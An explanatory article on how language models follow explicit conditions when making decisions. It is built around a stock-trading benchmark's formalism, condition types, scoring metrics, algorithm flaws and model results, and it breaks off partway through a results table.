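# How well language models follow explicit conditions when making decisions, and why conditional instructions are hard

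## What it means to decide under conditions: scenario, condition, action and utility

Conditional decision-making means choosing the best available action when an instruction limits which actions are acceptable. Language models do this when asked to plan a trip, draw up a staff rota or settle a refund under company rules. Suppose a traveller writes: "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for Friday. Spend at most €150, stay out of the old town, and if breakfast costs extra, pick somewhere close to a café." The model has to discard hotels that cost more than €150 or are in the old town. For each remaining hotel, it has to check whether breakfast costs extra and, if so, whether there is a café close by. It then has to choose the best hotel that meets the conditions. A mistake at any step can produce a bad booking, and it is often impossible to tell from the booking alone which step went wrong.

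### The four components

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CONDESION-BENCH*, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) about stock trading, describe such tasks with four components. The scenario is the written description of the situation, including the goal, the options and any useful data. The conditions are the stated requirements. The action is what the decision-maker chooses, and the utility is a number saying how good that action's result is for the goal. The aim is then:

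a* = argmax over a in A of E[U_S(a)], subject to f(a, c₁) × f(a, c₂) × … × f(a, c_m) = 1

Here A is the set of all possible actions and a* is the one to choose. U_S(a) is the utility of action a in scenario S, E is the expected value, and "argmax" means "the action that maximizes the expression after it". The conditions are c₁ to c_m. The function f(a, c) equals 1 if action a meets condition c and 0 if it doesn't. An action that meets every condition is called feasible. Because the formula multiplies the values of f, a single 0 makes the product 0, so an action that breaks even one condition is ruled out, however high its utility.

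Although S does not appear inside f, checking a condition depends partly on reading the scenario correctly. For example, checking "buy only shares that rose yesterday" requires looking up yesterday's prices in the scenario.

The expected utility part of the formula comes from decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a walker who would rather not carry an umbrella on a sunny day but would much rather have one in the rain. The right choice depends on how likely rain is and how much the walker minds each outcome. An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a share with an even chance of gaining $20 or losing $8 has an expected gain of $6.

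The "subject to" part comes from constrained optimisation, which means finding the best value of some quantity when rules exclude some of the choices. Hwang and colleagues also point to the constrained Markov decision process, a model from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In this model, an agent takes a sequence of actions, each with a reward and a cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy (a way of choosing actions) as feasible if its total cost per run stays within a limit on average, so some individual runs can exceed the limit. The Lisbon traveller's limit is stricter, since a €200 room on Friday breaks it however cheap the last trip was. Hwang and colleagues likewise want one valid action, in one step, from a written instruction.

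### Fixed lists and compositional actions

Many tests of decision-making give the model a short list, such as "buy Nvidia, buy Amazon or buy Meta". Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, used such a list in an earlier model that already combined a scenario, constraints and utility. Real purchases are rarely so simple, because the buyer also decides how much of each thing to buy. Hwang and colleagues therefore write an action as a series of pairs:

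a = [(v₁, α₁), …, (vₙ, αₙ)]

Each v is a decision variable, such as a particular stock, and each α is the allocation to it, such as the number of shares. The allocation can also be a yes or no for each patient in medical triage, or a continuous value such as speed in driving. The set of these actions is a compositional action space.

Hwang and colleagues favor this design partly because a model can do well on a short list by eliminating implausible options, which makes its score depend heavily on which options the test's designers included. A model that has to build its own action has no options to eliminate. Some conditions also make little sense with a list of single shares, since a model can't "buy at least two kinds" by picking one item.

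*JevSpawn* (2026) contains a very small compositional action space, in which each move combines a direction with a number of steps. A player may move one step north, or one or two steps east. Two directions and two step counts would give four combinations, but the rules exclude two steps north, which leaves three. JevSpawn builds this restriction into the action space, so the player is never offered the forbidden move. Someone typing an instruction to a chatbot usually can't restrict the model's options this way. They have to state the condition in a sentence, and the model has to apply it while composing the answer.

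### A worked example with three shares

Suppose a buyer can buy any whole number of each of three shares. Share A costs $100 and has an expected gain of $1, share B costs $250 and has an expected gain of $6, and share C costs $400 and has an expected gain of $5. Yesterday A and C rose, and B fell. The buyer wants the largest expected gain, on three conditions: spend at most $1,000, buy at least two kinds of share, and buy only shares that rose yesterday.

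| Conditions in force | Feasible actions | Best action | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $1,000 | 45 | Four B | $24 |
| The budget, and at least two kinds | 28 | Three B and two A | $20 |
| The budget, at least two kinds, and only shares that rose | 8 | Two C and two A | $12 |

Without the budget, there would be no best action, since buying twice as much would always double the expected gain. The budget leaves 45 possible actions, including buying nothing. B has the highest expected gain per dollar, so buying four B is best.

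The requirement to buy two kinds removes 17 of the 45 actions: buying nothing, the ten purchases of A alone, the four of B alone and the two of C alone. This rules out four B, and the best remaining action is three B and two A, with an expected gain $4 lower. The last condition then removes the 20 remaining purchases that include any B. That leaves eight, each with one or two C and at least one A, and the best is two C and two A.

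In this example, each tempting wrong answer has a higher expected gain than the right one. Choosing three B and two A would earn $20 and meet two of the three conditions, but f is 0 for the third, so the choice isn't feasible. A model that seeks the highest gain and checks the conditions loosely will tend to choose an answer like this.

A model can also choose the right action while ignoring a condition. Suppose it ignores the requirement for two kinds but applies the other two conditions. It now has 21 actions to choose from instead of eight, but the best is still two C and two A. A correct final choice is therefore weak evidence that a model used every condition it received.

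### Hard, soft and unstated conditions

All three conditions in the share example are hard, meaning that an action that breaks any of them is ruled out. People also state soft conditions, which they would rather see met but will give up for a good enough reason. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a planning system that lets users label their own conditions as hard or soft. In its staff schedule example, "A worker can only take one shift at a time" is a hard rule, while two consecutive days off is a preference.

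The model represents a soft condition as a penalty subtracted from the utility of any action that violates it. Suppose the share example has only the budget and the demand for two kinds, and that demand is soft. Four B earns $24, and three B with two A earns $20. If the penalty for buying only one kind is $3, four B is still the better choice, at $21 to $20, but a $5 penalty reduces it to $19 and makes the mix better. The buyer's choice changes when the penalty passes $4, which is the amount the buyer gives up by meeting the condition.

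Few people could put such a figure on their own preferences. Lee and colleagues report that users of earlier systems found numerical weights hard to interpret, so their system just labels conditions as hard or soft. It checks hard conditions with formal verification software and leaves soft ones to a language model's judgement. Instructions to models often mix the two kinds. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, mostly lists considerations for Claude to weigh, but also includes some "hard constraints", which are things Claude should never do.

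Other conditions go unstated. Someone who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space doesn't expect to lose the only copy of a current project. That condition is hard even though it is unstated, so whether a condition is stated is separate from how strictly it binds. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) also classifies these separately, and it distinguishes conditions by when they become known. A legal privacy requirement is usually known beforehand, whereas a user may mention a preference halfway through a conversation.

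The document-deletion example comes from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), which tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with unstated requirements. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios in February 2026. The set was deliberately hard, as the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in agents (models that act through software) working in simulated environments. The agents succeeded on 85–96% of tasks when the instruction fully specified the action, but on 29–53% when feasibility depended on facts the instruction didn't mention. The tasks also varied in complexity, so missing information may not account for the whole drop. A model can fail on an unstated condition simply because it didn't infer it, but that explanation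 is much less plausible when the condition is in the prompt.

### Restrictions and branching rules

"Conditional" here can refer to a restriction or a branching rule. A restriction, such as a budget, applies throughout and removes actions. A branching rule has the form "if P, do A; otherwise do B", where P is a statement about the case. To follow it, a model has to judge whether P is true and then take the matching action. *Test, then Route* (2026) finds this form in rules from real prompts, such as those that tell a model to block or allow content.

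A branching rule can be rewritten as restrictions. Take a rule with only one branch and add it to the share example: "If the market opened lower today, spend at most $500." On a day when the market opened lower, f equals 1 only for purchases of $500 or less. On any other day, f equals 1 for every purchase. Optimisation software often handles such rules with a "big-M" constraint, which *Exact Hull Reformulation for Quadratically Constrained Generalized Disjunctive Programs* (2025) describes. For this rule it would read:

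cost(a) − 500 ≤ M × (1 − y)

The switch y is 1 if the market opened lower and 0 if it didn't, and M is a number large enough that the limit has no effect when y is 0. When y is 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the purchase can cost at most $500. When y is 0 and M is 500, the purchase can cost up to $1,000, which is already the budget's limit. Every purchase within the budget then meets the rule automatically, so the condition is inert.

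A rule with two branches becomes two restrictions, "if P, do A" and "if not P, do B". Only one of them applies in any given case, so following the rule means knowing which one to ignore.

The share example shows two ways a model can get this wrong. If the market opened lower, the only one of the eight feasible purchases that costs $500 or less is one C and one A, with an expected gain of $6. A model that buys two C and two A that day has failed to apply a rule that holds. This is under-application, and any check of the conditions will catch it. If the market opened higher and the model still limits itself to $500, this is over-application, and buying one C and one A breaks no condition. The only sign of the error is an expected gain $6 lower than it could have been, which poor arithmetic could also explain. To tell the explanations apart, a tester would have to give the model both days and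 see whether its choice changes for the right reason.

*Beyond Similarity* (2026) uses a language model to decide which rules from an instruction document apply to a given task. To guard against over-application, it gives the model each rule's condition but not its action, because the model may select a rule whose action looks useful even when the condition is false. *Learning When Skills Work* (2026) covers both kinds of error with a single score, the share of cases in which an agent correctly acts when the condition holds or holds back when it doesn't. But if the condition holds in nine cases out of ten, an agent that always acts will score 90% without checking it.

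Philosophers disagree about whether a rule counts as satisfied when its condition isn't met. In *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, Vranas (2008) holds that an instruction such as "if he proposes, marry him" can be satisfied, violated or, if no proposal comes, "avoided". Vranas compares it to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if its condition isn't met. Michael Dummett argued that the distinction between satisfying and avoiding an instruction doesn't matter, since neither leads to punishment or reward. Vranas replies that without it, "if it rains at noon, close the window at noon" would have the same logical structure as "if you don't close the window at noon, let it not rain at noon".

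Dummett's two values are enough for choosing an action, and Hwang and colleagues' f has only two. The third value is more useful for grading. If a model ignores ten one-branch rules, only two of which apply, two-valued grading counts 80% of the rules as satisfied even if the model breaks both that apply.

Sometimes the decision-maker controls whether a rule applies. Dummett's example is "if you go out, wear your coat": someone who can't find the coat can comply by staying in. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) gives a mathematical encoding for rules whose "if" part depends on the chosen action. If we add the rule "if you buy two or more C, buy at least three A" to the original share example, every purchase with two C is ruled out, because two C and three A would cost $1,100. The best choice becomes one C and six A, with an expected gain of $11, and the new rule doesn't apply to that purchase.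 A model can't determine whether such a rule applies before it starts choosing, because that depends on which action it is considering.

The rewriting also assumes that the decision-maker can find out whether P is true and that the rule has no hidden exceptions. In *Compliance and Command III*, the philosopher Kit Fine treats conditional instructions as plans that say what to do in each situation, and notes that such a plan is little help to someone who can't tell which situation they are in. Fine also separates strict rules from defeasible ones, which hold only when nothing unusual interferes. "If it rains, take an umbrella" may not be meant for a day of rain and strong wind. A model that chooses to leave the umbrella at home on such a day may have missed the rule, or it may have recognized an unstated exception. A test can count that choice as an error only if the instruction makes clear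 that the rule has no exceptions.

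## How a stock-trading benchmark measures condition-following

The share example above was small enough to list every feasible purchase, so it was easy to judge a buyer's choice. In CONDESION-BENCH, Hwang and colleagues also judge choices, but with real companies and prices. Each case asks a language model what it would buy as a trader on a particular morning, under three conditions. The researchers then check whether the purchase meets each condition and compare its profit with the best and worst profits the conditions allowed.

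### One trading day, one test case

The benchmark has 251 cases, one for each trading day from October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025. The model can buy shares in any of 15 large US companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Tesla, Amazon, Walmart, Visa, Mastercard, ExxonMobil and Eli Lilly. The model buys at the day's opening price and sells everything at the closing price, and the utility is the profit.

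Hwang and colleagues picked 15 companies near the top of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to avoid extreme price swings. They covered several industries so that some conditions could refer to an industry. They limited the list to 15 because a longer one might measure how much text a model can handle instead of how well it reasons.

For each stock, the model receives two weeks of daily prices and trading volumes (the number of shares traded), the latest quarterly balance sheet and income statement, and three days of news articles, each labelled with its sentiment. It also receives a four-sentence summary of the wider market, which GPT-4o wrote from daily news. All of this information dates from before the decision.

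The researchers chose finance because it combines varied data with conditions that are easy to verify, and because anyone can calculate the profit from two prices. They note that in other high-stakes fields, privacy, law and ethics restrict access to real cases and to reliable measures of success. The task is narrow, though, and they acknowledge that results from one-day trades may not carry over to longer investments, let alone to other fields.

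Another risk of using past prices is that a model may have seen the closing prices during training. The main experiments therefore use models whose training data ended before the test period. GPT-5 is the one borderline case, since the researchers list its cutoff as October 2024, the first month of the test.

In the prompt, the researchers tell the model to act as an expert economist and choose one purchase that strictly follows the conditions and aims for the highest profit. The market data come next, and the conditions come near the end, right after a reminder of the goal. The model must answer with a structured list of stocks and quantities. The researchers shuffle the stocks in each case so that a model can't gain or lose by favoring those at the top.

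They based this prompt on one from *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a method that guides language models through decisions under uncertainty. In its much simpler stock test, the model saw two years of monthly prices and picked one stock to buy on December 1, 2023 and sell on December 29. *DeLLMa* left portfolios of several stocks to future work. Its 120 stock problems also drew on the same seven stocks over the same month, so a model that happened to favor that month's best performer would have done well on many of them. Spreading the cases over 251 days, as this benchmark does, makes such luck less important.

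### The three types of condition

Every case has one variable condition, one contextual condition and one allocation condition. In the earlier share example, buying at least two kinds of share is a variable condition, buying only shares that rose yesterday is a contextual condition, and the budget is an allocation condition. The researchers wrote 29 templates by hand and filled in the stocks, industries and numbers at random. In the examples below, N stands for one of those numbers.

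| Type | What it restricts | Templates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Which stocks to buy, or how many different ones | 6 | "I should buy more than N kinds of stocks." |
| Contextual | Which stocks qualify, given facts in the data | 22 | "I should buy the stock without any negative news." |
| Allocation | How much to buy | 1 | "I should buy more than N shares of any single stock." |

The six variable templates require or exclude a named stock, set a minimum or maximum number of different stocks, and restrict purchases to one industry or exclude one. Some are much easier to meet by accident than others. A model that ignored the conditions and picked three of the 15 stocks at random would meet "except for Tesla" 80% of the time, but "including Tesla" only 20% of the time. Meeting the first condition is therefore much weaker evidence that the condition affected the model's choices.

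Contextual conditions depend on facts that the model has to look up. Eight of the templates concern prices, six trading volume, four income, two the balance sheet and two news. The easiest require a single comparison, such as whether a stock's current price is higher than its last one. A harder one, finding stocks that rose on more than N days in the past two weeks, requires checking about nine daily changes for each stock, or roughly 135 for all 15.

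Obeying a contextual condition can take much less work than choosing well under it. A model can give an acceptable answer as soon as it has found enough stocks that qualify, but it has to check every stock to find the best answer.

These templates are also slightly ambiguous. "I should buy the stock without any negative news" could mean that at least one stock purchased must meet the condition. Hwang and colleagues evidently mean that every stock purchased must meet it, since they describe contextual conditions as ruling out stocks.

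The allocation condition is less clear. Hwang and colleagues describe allocation conditions as limits on resources, above all a budget, but the only allocation template they list sets a minimum number of shares. The printed prompt has no separate line for a budget either, although the space for conditions could include one. Some budget must apply, because the researchers state that the set of feasible purchases is finite, and a minimum alone wouldn't make it finite. The search procedure described below also takes a budget as an input.

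A model may fail different allocation conditions for different reasons. To stay within a budget, it has to multiply each quantity by a price and add up the results, so a failure suggests poor arithmetic. To exceed a minimum, it only has to write a large enough number, provided it has understood whether "any single stock" means at least one stock or every stock it buys. Failing that condition suggests that the model misread or overlooked it.

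The output instructions can also conflict with the conditions. A model is supposed to return an empty list if it finds no profitable purchase, but an empty list can't meet a condition that requires Tesla or more than two kinds of stock. A model that buys nothing because it expects every permitted stock to fall can therefore be counted as breaking a condition.

The researchers draw three conditions at random for each day, and redraw all three if no purchase can meet them. Every case therefore has an answer, but the conditions are somewhat looser than they would be if every draw were kept. For example, requiring stocks to have risen on each of the last eight days will often leave nothing to buy, so that condition is less likely to be kept than one requiring two days of rises. Each day appears with only one set of conditions, so the benchmark can't show what a model would have bought that morning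 without one of them.

All 29 templates in the stock benchmark are restrictions, and none is a branching rule. All three conditions apply in every case. A contextual condition determines which stocks qualify, but the condition itself applies regardless of the day's data. *GroundCocoa*, an Ohio State University test in which models match flights to a traveller's requirements, does include branching rules. In one request, the traveller wants a flight after 8 pm if leaving on Friday but has a different preference for Saturday, so the model has to work out which requirement applies.

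The benchmark has no inert conditions, so a model that treats every condition as binding is never wrong to do so. The benchmark can detect under-application, as when a model buys a stock with bad news despite the rule against it, but it can't test for over-application. All its conditions are also hard. Hwang and colleagues leave soft and unstated conditions to future work.

### Finding the best and worst feasible purchases

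The researchers judge a purchase by comparing it with the best and worst feasible purchases. They use the closing prices, which the model is not given, to calculate what those purchases would have earned. They treat this calculation as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag with limited capacity. The budget is the capacity, a share's opening price is its weight, and its price change during the day is its value.

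The printed procedure, Algorithm 1, builds up purchases one share at a time. It goes through every possible total cost, from the smallest up to the budget, and stores the most profitable purchase it has found at each one. In the share example with only the $1,000 budget, suppose it has reached $500. It can get there in three ways:

- Add one A ($100) to the best purchase costing $400, which is one C. The total gain is $6.
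- Add one B ($250) to the best purchase costing $250, which is one B. The total gain is $12.
- Add one C ($400) to the best purchase costing $100, which is one A. The total gain is $6.

It stores two B for $500. Once it reaches $1,000, it compares the stored purchases and picks the one with the highest gain, four B. It finds the worst purchase the same way, by looking for the largest loss.

This works well when the only condition is a budget. But the printed version also checks all the other conditions each time it adds a share, and rejects any purchase that doesn't meet them yet. Suppose the buyer must have more than two kinds of stock. The procedure starts with nothing and tries one share of A, which it rejects because that is only one kind. It rejects one share of B and one share of C for the same reason, so it never stores a purchase that it could extend to three kinds. At the end it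 returns an empty purchase as both the best and the worst, even though that doesn't meet the condition either.

The same thing happens with "more than N shares of any single stock" whenever N is 1 or more, because the first share never brings the total above N. That is the only allocation template in the list, so the printed procedure would fail on almost every case if the researchers used the template as written.

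A maximum causes a different problem. Suppose a buyer has $600 and must buy fewer than two kinds of stock. Stock P costs $200 and gains $3, while stock Q costs $400 and gains $7. The best purchase is three P, for a gain of $9. But at $400 the procedure stores one Q, because its gain of $7 beats the $6 from two P. At $600 it adds a P to that Q and rejects the result, which has two kinds. It can't add a third P to the two P because it has already discarded them, so it returns one Q as the best purchase. A model that bought three P would then appear to have beaten the best possible result.

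These faults are in the printed algorithm, which is probably not exactly what the researchers ran. Hwang and colleagues write in the main text that they can enumerate every purchase that meets the conditions, and a full enumeration would have neither fault. One line of the printed version also refers to a stored purchase without specifying whether it is the most profitable one or the one with the largest loss, so the algorithm looks more like a sketch than working code. The researchers also report how close each model came to the best purchase, which they couldn't have calculated if the best and worst purchases had both been empty. Still, anyone reproducing the benchmark would have to write a different procedure.

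One solution is to choose the set of stocks first. With 15 stocks there are 32,767 possible sets, and a program can drop those that break a variable or contextual condition. For each remaining set, it buys one share of every stock, adds enough shares to meet any minimum, and spends the rest of the budget with the ordinary knapsack method. Buying more shares of stocks already in the set doesn't change how many different stocks the purchase contains, so this avoids both faults.

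Another solution is to state all the conditions as equations and inequalities and give them to an optimisation program. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) takes this approach to check a planner that divides small sums of money among investments. It gives each investment an amount x and a switch z, which is 1 if the planner places an order and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest order worth placing, m, then becomes a simple constraint:

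x ≥ m × z, with x = 0 unless z = 1

An order must be either zero or at least m. For the share example, "at least two kinds" would become z_A + z_B + z_C ≥ 2, with m equal to one share. These constraints apply to the finished purchase, so a purchase can still be the answer even if it would break a minimum after its first share. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* uses its program to find the most cash that the planner could invest, but the same constraints would also work for maximizing profit.

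### Scoring a purchase

Hwang and colleagues use two scores for condition-following and one for profit. As before, f is 1 if a condition is met and 0 if it is broken, but m is now the number of conditions, which is always three.

The decision satisfaction rate (DSR) records whether an action meets all the conditions at once:

DSR = f(a, c₁) × f(a, c₂) × … × f(a, c_m)

The condition satisfaction rate (CSR) is the share of the conditions that the action meets:

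CSR = [f(a, c₁) + f(a, c₂) + … + f(a, c_m)] / m

A model's reported DSR and CSR are averages over all its decisions. Normalized utility (NU) applies only to feasible actions, and places each one on a scale from the worst feasible action to the best:

NU = [U(a) − U(a_min)] / [U(a_max) − U(a_min)]

Here U(a) is the profit from the model's action, while U(a_min) and U(a_max) are the lowest and highest profits from any feasible action.

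In the share example with all three conditions, the worst feasible purchase is one C and one A, which gains $6, and the best is two C and two A, which gains $12. If we treat the expected gains as the actual gains for the day, four possible answers score as follows:

| Purchase | Gain | Conditions met | DSR | CSR | NU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two C and two A | $12 | All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One C and four A | $9 | All three | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
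| Three B and two A | $20 | Budget, two kinds | 0 | 2/3 | Not scored |
| Four B | $24 | Budget | 0 | 1/3 | Not scored |

Buying one C and four A gains $3 more than the worst feasible purchase, and the best feasible purchase gains $6 more, so the NU is 0.5. A model that gave these four answers in four identical cases would have a DSR of 50%, a CSR of 75% and an NU of 0.75, which is the average for the first two answers only.

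DSR is never higher than CSR, and the gap between them depends on how the failures are spread. Suppose each case has three conditions and a model meets 80% of all conditions. If it breaks all three in some cases and none in the rest, its DSR is also 80%. If it never breaks more than one per case, 60% of cases contain a failure and its DSR is only 40%. If it meets each condition independently with a probability of 80%, its DSR is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A DSR well below the CSR isn't enough to show that conditions interfere with each other, because independent mistakes would also produce a gap.

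The researchers use NU because there are so many possible purchases that counting exact matches with the best one would reveal very little. For example, buying one C and six A gains $11, which is $1 less than the best purchase. Its NU is 0.83, but an exact-match score would rate it no higher than the worst feasible purchase.

Liu and colleagues also reported a normalized utility, but they divided the chosen option's utility by the best available utility, so one C and four A would score $9/$12, or 0.75. This method gives misleading scores when every option loses money. If the best feasible purchase loses $2 and the model's purchase loses $4, the score is 2, as if the model had done twice as well as the best. If the worst feasible purchase loses $6, the NU used by Hwang's team is 0.5, which correctly places the model's purchase halfway between the worst and the best.

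An NU of 0.5 can be slightly worse than random choice. The eight feasible purchases in the share example have an average gain of $9.25, so picking one at random would give an average NU of about 0.54. The average for random choice varies from day to day with how profits are spread across the feasible purchases. NU is undefined when every feasible purchase earns the same amount, because the formula then divides by zero.

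NU covers only feasible actions, so each model's average comes from the days on which it met all three conditions. A model that meets them only on easy days is judged on its profits from those days alone, while a model that also meets them on difficult days is judged on its profits from both.

NU would be misleading for purchases that break a condition. Buying four shares of B would score 3, above the intended maximum of 1, and a model could score even higher by exceeding the budget. Hwang and colleagues therefore score these purchases with normalized return (NR). It has the same form as NU but uses profit per dollar spent instead of profit, and its limits are set by the best and worst single stocks, whether or not the conditions allow them. In the share example, A gains 1% of its price, C gains 1.25% and B gains 2.4%. Four shares of B have an NR of 1, and three of B and two of A have an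 NR of about 0.79. A high NR on a forbidden purchase means that the model chose profitable stocks but didn't follow its instructions.

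## What the stock-trading benchmark found, and what its scores can show

Hwang and colleagues tested 16 models on the 251 trading days, and results varied widely. GPT-5-mini met all three conditions on 229 days, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on 27. The table below shows eight of the models. DSR is the share of days on which a model met all three conditions, and CSR is the share of individual conditions it met. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

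| Model | Version | Reasoning model | DSR | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | Yes | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 89.2% | 96.4% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 88.8% | 96.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | August 2025 | Yes | 75.3% | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | No | 63.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 51.4% | 79.7% |
| Mistral Small | June 2025 | No | 33.1% | 62.0% |
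| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | No | 10.8% | 44.5% |

The benchmark came out in April 2026, and its scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do much better, but nobody seems to have published scores for any released since the benchmark.

Each model answered each case once. With 251 cases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for a DSR near 50% and about 4 points for one near 90%. GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-5 comes from five days and could easily be luck, but the 37-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 is too large to be luck.

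### Is it harder to meet conditions together?

GPT-4.1 met 80% of its conditions but met all three on only 51% of days. Hwang and colleagues conclude from gaps like this that models without reasoning struggle to handle several conditions together, even when they handle each one reasonably well. But independent mistakes would produce about the same gap, as the earlier example with an 80% success rate showed.

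A better test is to multiply the success rates for the three types of condition and compare the product with the DSR. If failures are independent, the two should be equal. If combining the conditions causes extra failures, and those failures occur on different days, the DSR should be lower than the product. The next table shows this comparison for nine models.

| Model | Variable | Contextual | Allocation | Product of the three | Actual DSR |
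|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 96.8% | 100% | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 93.6% | 70.9% | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90.0% | 85.7% | 71.3% | 55.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.6% | 76.1% | 71.3% | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 79.7% | 69.7% | 49.8% | 51.4% |
| Mistral Large | 76.9% | 71.7% | 82.5% | 45.5% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.0% | 72.5% | 69.7% | 44.5% | 46.2% |
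| Mistral Small | 74.5% | 66.5% | 45.0% | 22.3% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 46.6% | 29.9% | 7.9% | 10.8% |

The table omits the two Gemini 2.0 models because their rates by type don't average to their reported CSR. The rates listed for Flash-Lite do average to the CSR reported for Flash, so the researchers may have mixed up some rows.

For eight of the nine models, the actual DSR is higher than the product. For GPT-5, the two differ by less than one day. Mistral Small met all three conditions on 83 days, but would have done so on only 56 if its failures on each condition were independent. Its failures tend to fall on the same days, perhaps because some days have harder conditions, or because an unusable answer fails all three.

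GPT-oss 120B broke 91 conditions, five more than the smaller GPT-oss 20B, so it has a lower CSR. It still has a higher DSR because its failures were bunched into 62 days, compared with 74 for the 20B model.

So independent failures are enough to explain the gap between CSR and DSR. This doesn't prove that combining conditions does no harm, because differences in difficulty between days could hide the harm. Suppose a model always meets each of three conditions on half the days, but has only a 60% chance of meeting each one on the other half. Its average rate is 80% for each condition, and the product of the three rates is 51%. But if failures are independent within each day, its DSR should be 61%, the average of 100% on the easy days and 22% on the hard ones. A DSR of 51% would match the product exactly, but it would be 10 points lower than expected because the failures were spread over more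 days than chance would predict.

Having to meet three conditions at once could also make models less likely to meet each one. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this, because every case has three conditions and they never measured how often a model meets a condition on its own. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, made that comparison with simple instructions about writing and computer code. They predicted how often models would follow all the instructions by multiplying the rates for each one. The average error was 1–5 points when they used rates measured with the other instructions present, and 15–34 points when they used rates for each instruction alone.

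One of their coding instructions set a maximum line length. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time when it was the only instruction, but only 20% when it came with five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. Another instruction asked for a copyright notice, which may have introduced long lines, so the drop could come from a clash between those two instructions rather than the number of instructions. Either way, multiplying the rates measured under the full set of instructions would not have shown the drop.

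Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, looked for such clashes directly by testing 22 writing instructions alone and in all 231 pairs. They compared each pair's success rate with the product of the two instructions' separate rates. In 15 pairs, the two instructions could not both be satisfied. Of the other 216, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 26 significantly more often than the product predicted. For example, it always followed "exactly five bullets" and always included an "Assumptions" section when given either instruction alone, but it never did both together. In 42 pairs, it did better than predicted. The effect of combining instructions seems to depend heavily on which ones are combined.

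*One Word, Different Action* (2026), a test of instructions for robots, takes another approach and gives a model the combined task only after it has passed each part separately. Three of its four models failed some of these combined tasks, while the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, passed them all. A failure can't come from a part that the model never passed, but it could come from inconsistency, because a model that passed a part once might fail it on a second try.

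The stock benchmark could use the same idea. Each trading day would need eight versions of the prompt: one with no conditions, three with one condition, three with two, and one with all three. This would take about 2,000 prompts per model and show whether a model that obeys a budget when it is the only condition stops obeying it when it also has to avoid bad news.

### What reasoning seems to add

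The reasoning models' advantage depends on the type of condition. Non-reasoning models such as GPT-4.1 do almost as well as GPT-5 on variable conditions, which concern the choice or number of stocks. They do worse on contextual conditions, which depend on facts in the data, and much worse on allocation conditions, which restrict how much to buy.

Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps involved. A model can often meet a variable condition as soon as it has identified the right stock, but the other types may require it to compare figures or add up costs. This explanation is plausible because a model that answers immediately has to write down quantities before it has worked out the total, while a reasoning model can calculate the total first and reduce the quantities if they cost too much.

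Calculation may matter more than looking up facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet without reasoning met 94% of contextual conditions, close to GPT-5's 97%, but it met only 71% of allocation conditions, while GPT-5 met all of them. If Claude had also met them all, and its other failures were independent, its DSR would have been about 85%, closing most of the gap with GPT-5's 89%. Mistral Large's highest score was on allocation conditions, so the order of difficulty isn't the same for every model.

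It is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from reasoning, because the researchers did not test any model both with and without it. In addition, all six reasoning models in the main experiment come from OpenAI, while the other ten models come from five companies. The closest comparison is between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, whose versions date from the same week and have the same knowledge cutoff, but they differ in training and perhaps in size.

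The output format makes the comparison less fair to the non-reasoning models. Every model had to return its answer as structured data, so the non-reasoning models had no obvious place to do their calculations. GPT-4.1 might have closed part of the gap if the prompt had let it write out its calculations before answering.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran the missing kind of control on a different task by testing five Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The models answered 541 prompts with checkable instructions such as "no commas". Switching reasoning on lowered the share of prompts on which the models followed every instruction by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. But between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from a pass to a failure or the reverse.

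Whether success rose or fell depended on the type of instruction. It rose by about 5 points on instructions that involved counting or coordinating parts of the answer, and fell by about 9 points on those that required an exact form, where one stray character means failure. Longer answers accounted for much of that fall. Senthil Kumar drew up these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which makes the split less surprising, but four Hunyuan models then showed the same split.

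Counting stocks and staying within a budget resemble the instructions that models followed better with reasoning. The study therefore suggests that reasoning helps with such conditions, but it gives no reason to assume that reasoning accounts for the full 37-point gap between GPT-4.1 and o3.

Hwang and colleagues also tested eight later models on about 125 days from April to September 2025. They reported these results separately because the models have later training cutoffs. They classed the first six as reasoning models.

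| Model | DSR | CSR | NU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 89.7% | 96.6% | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 96.3% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 84.0% | 94.4% | 0.38 |
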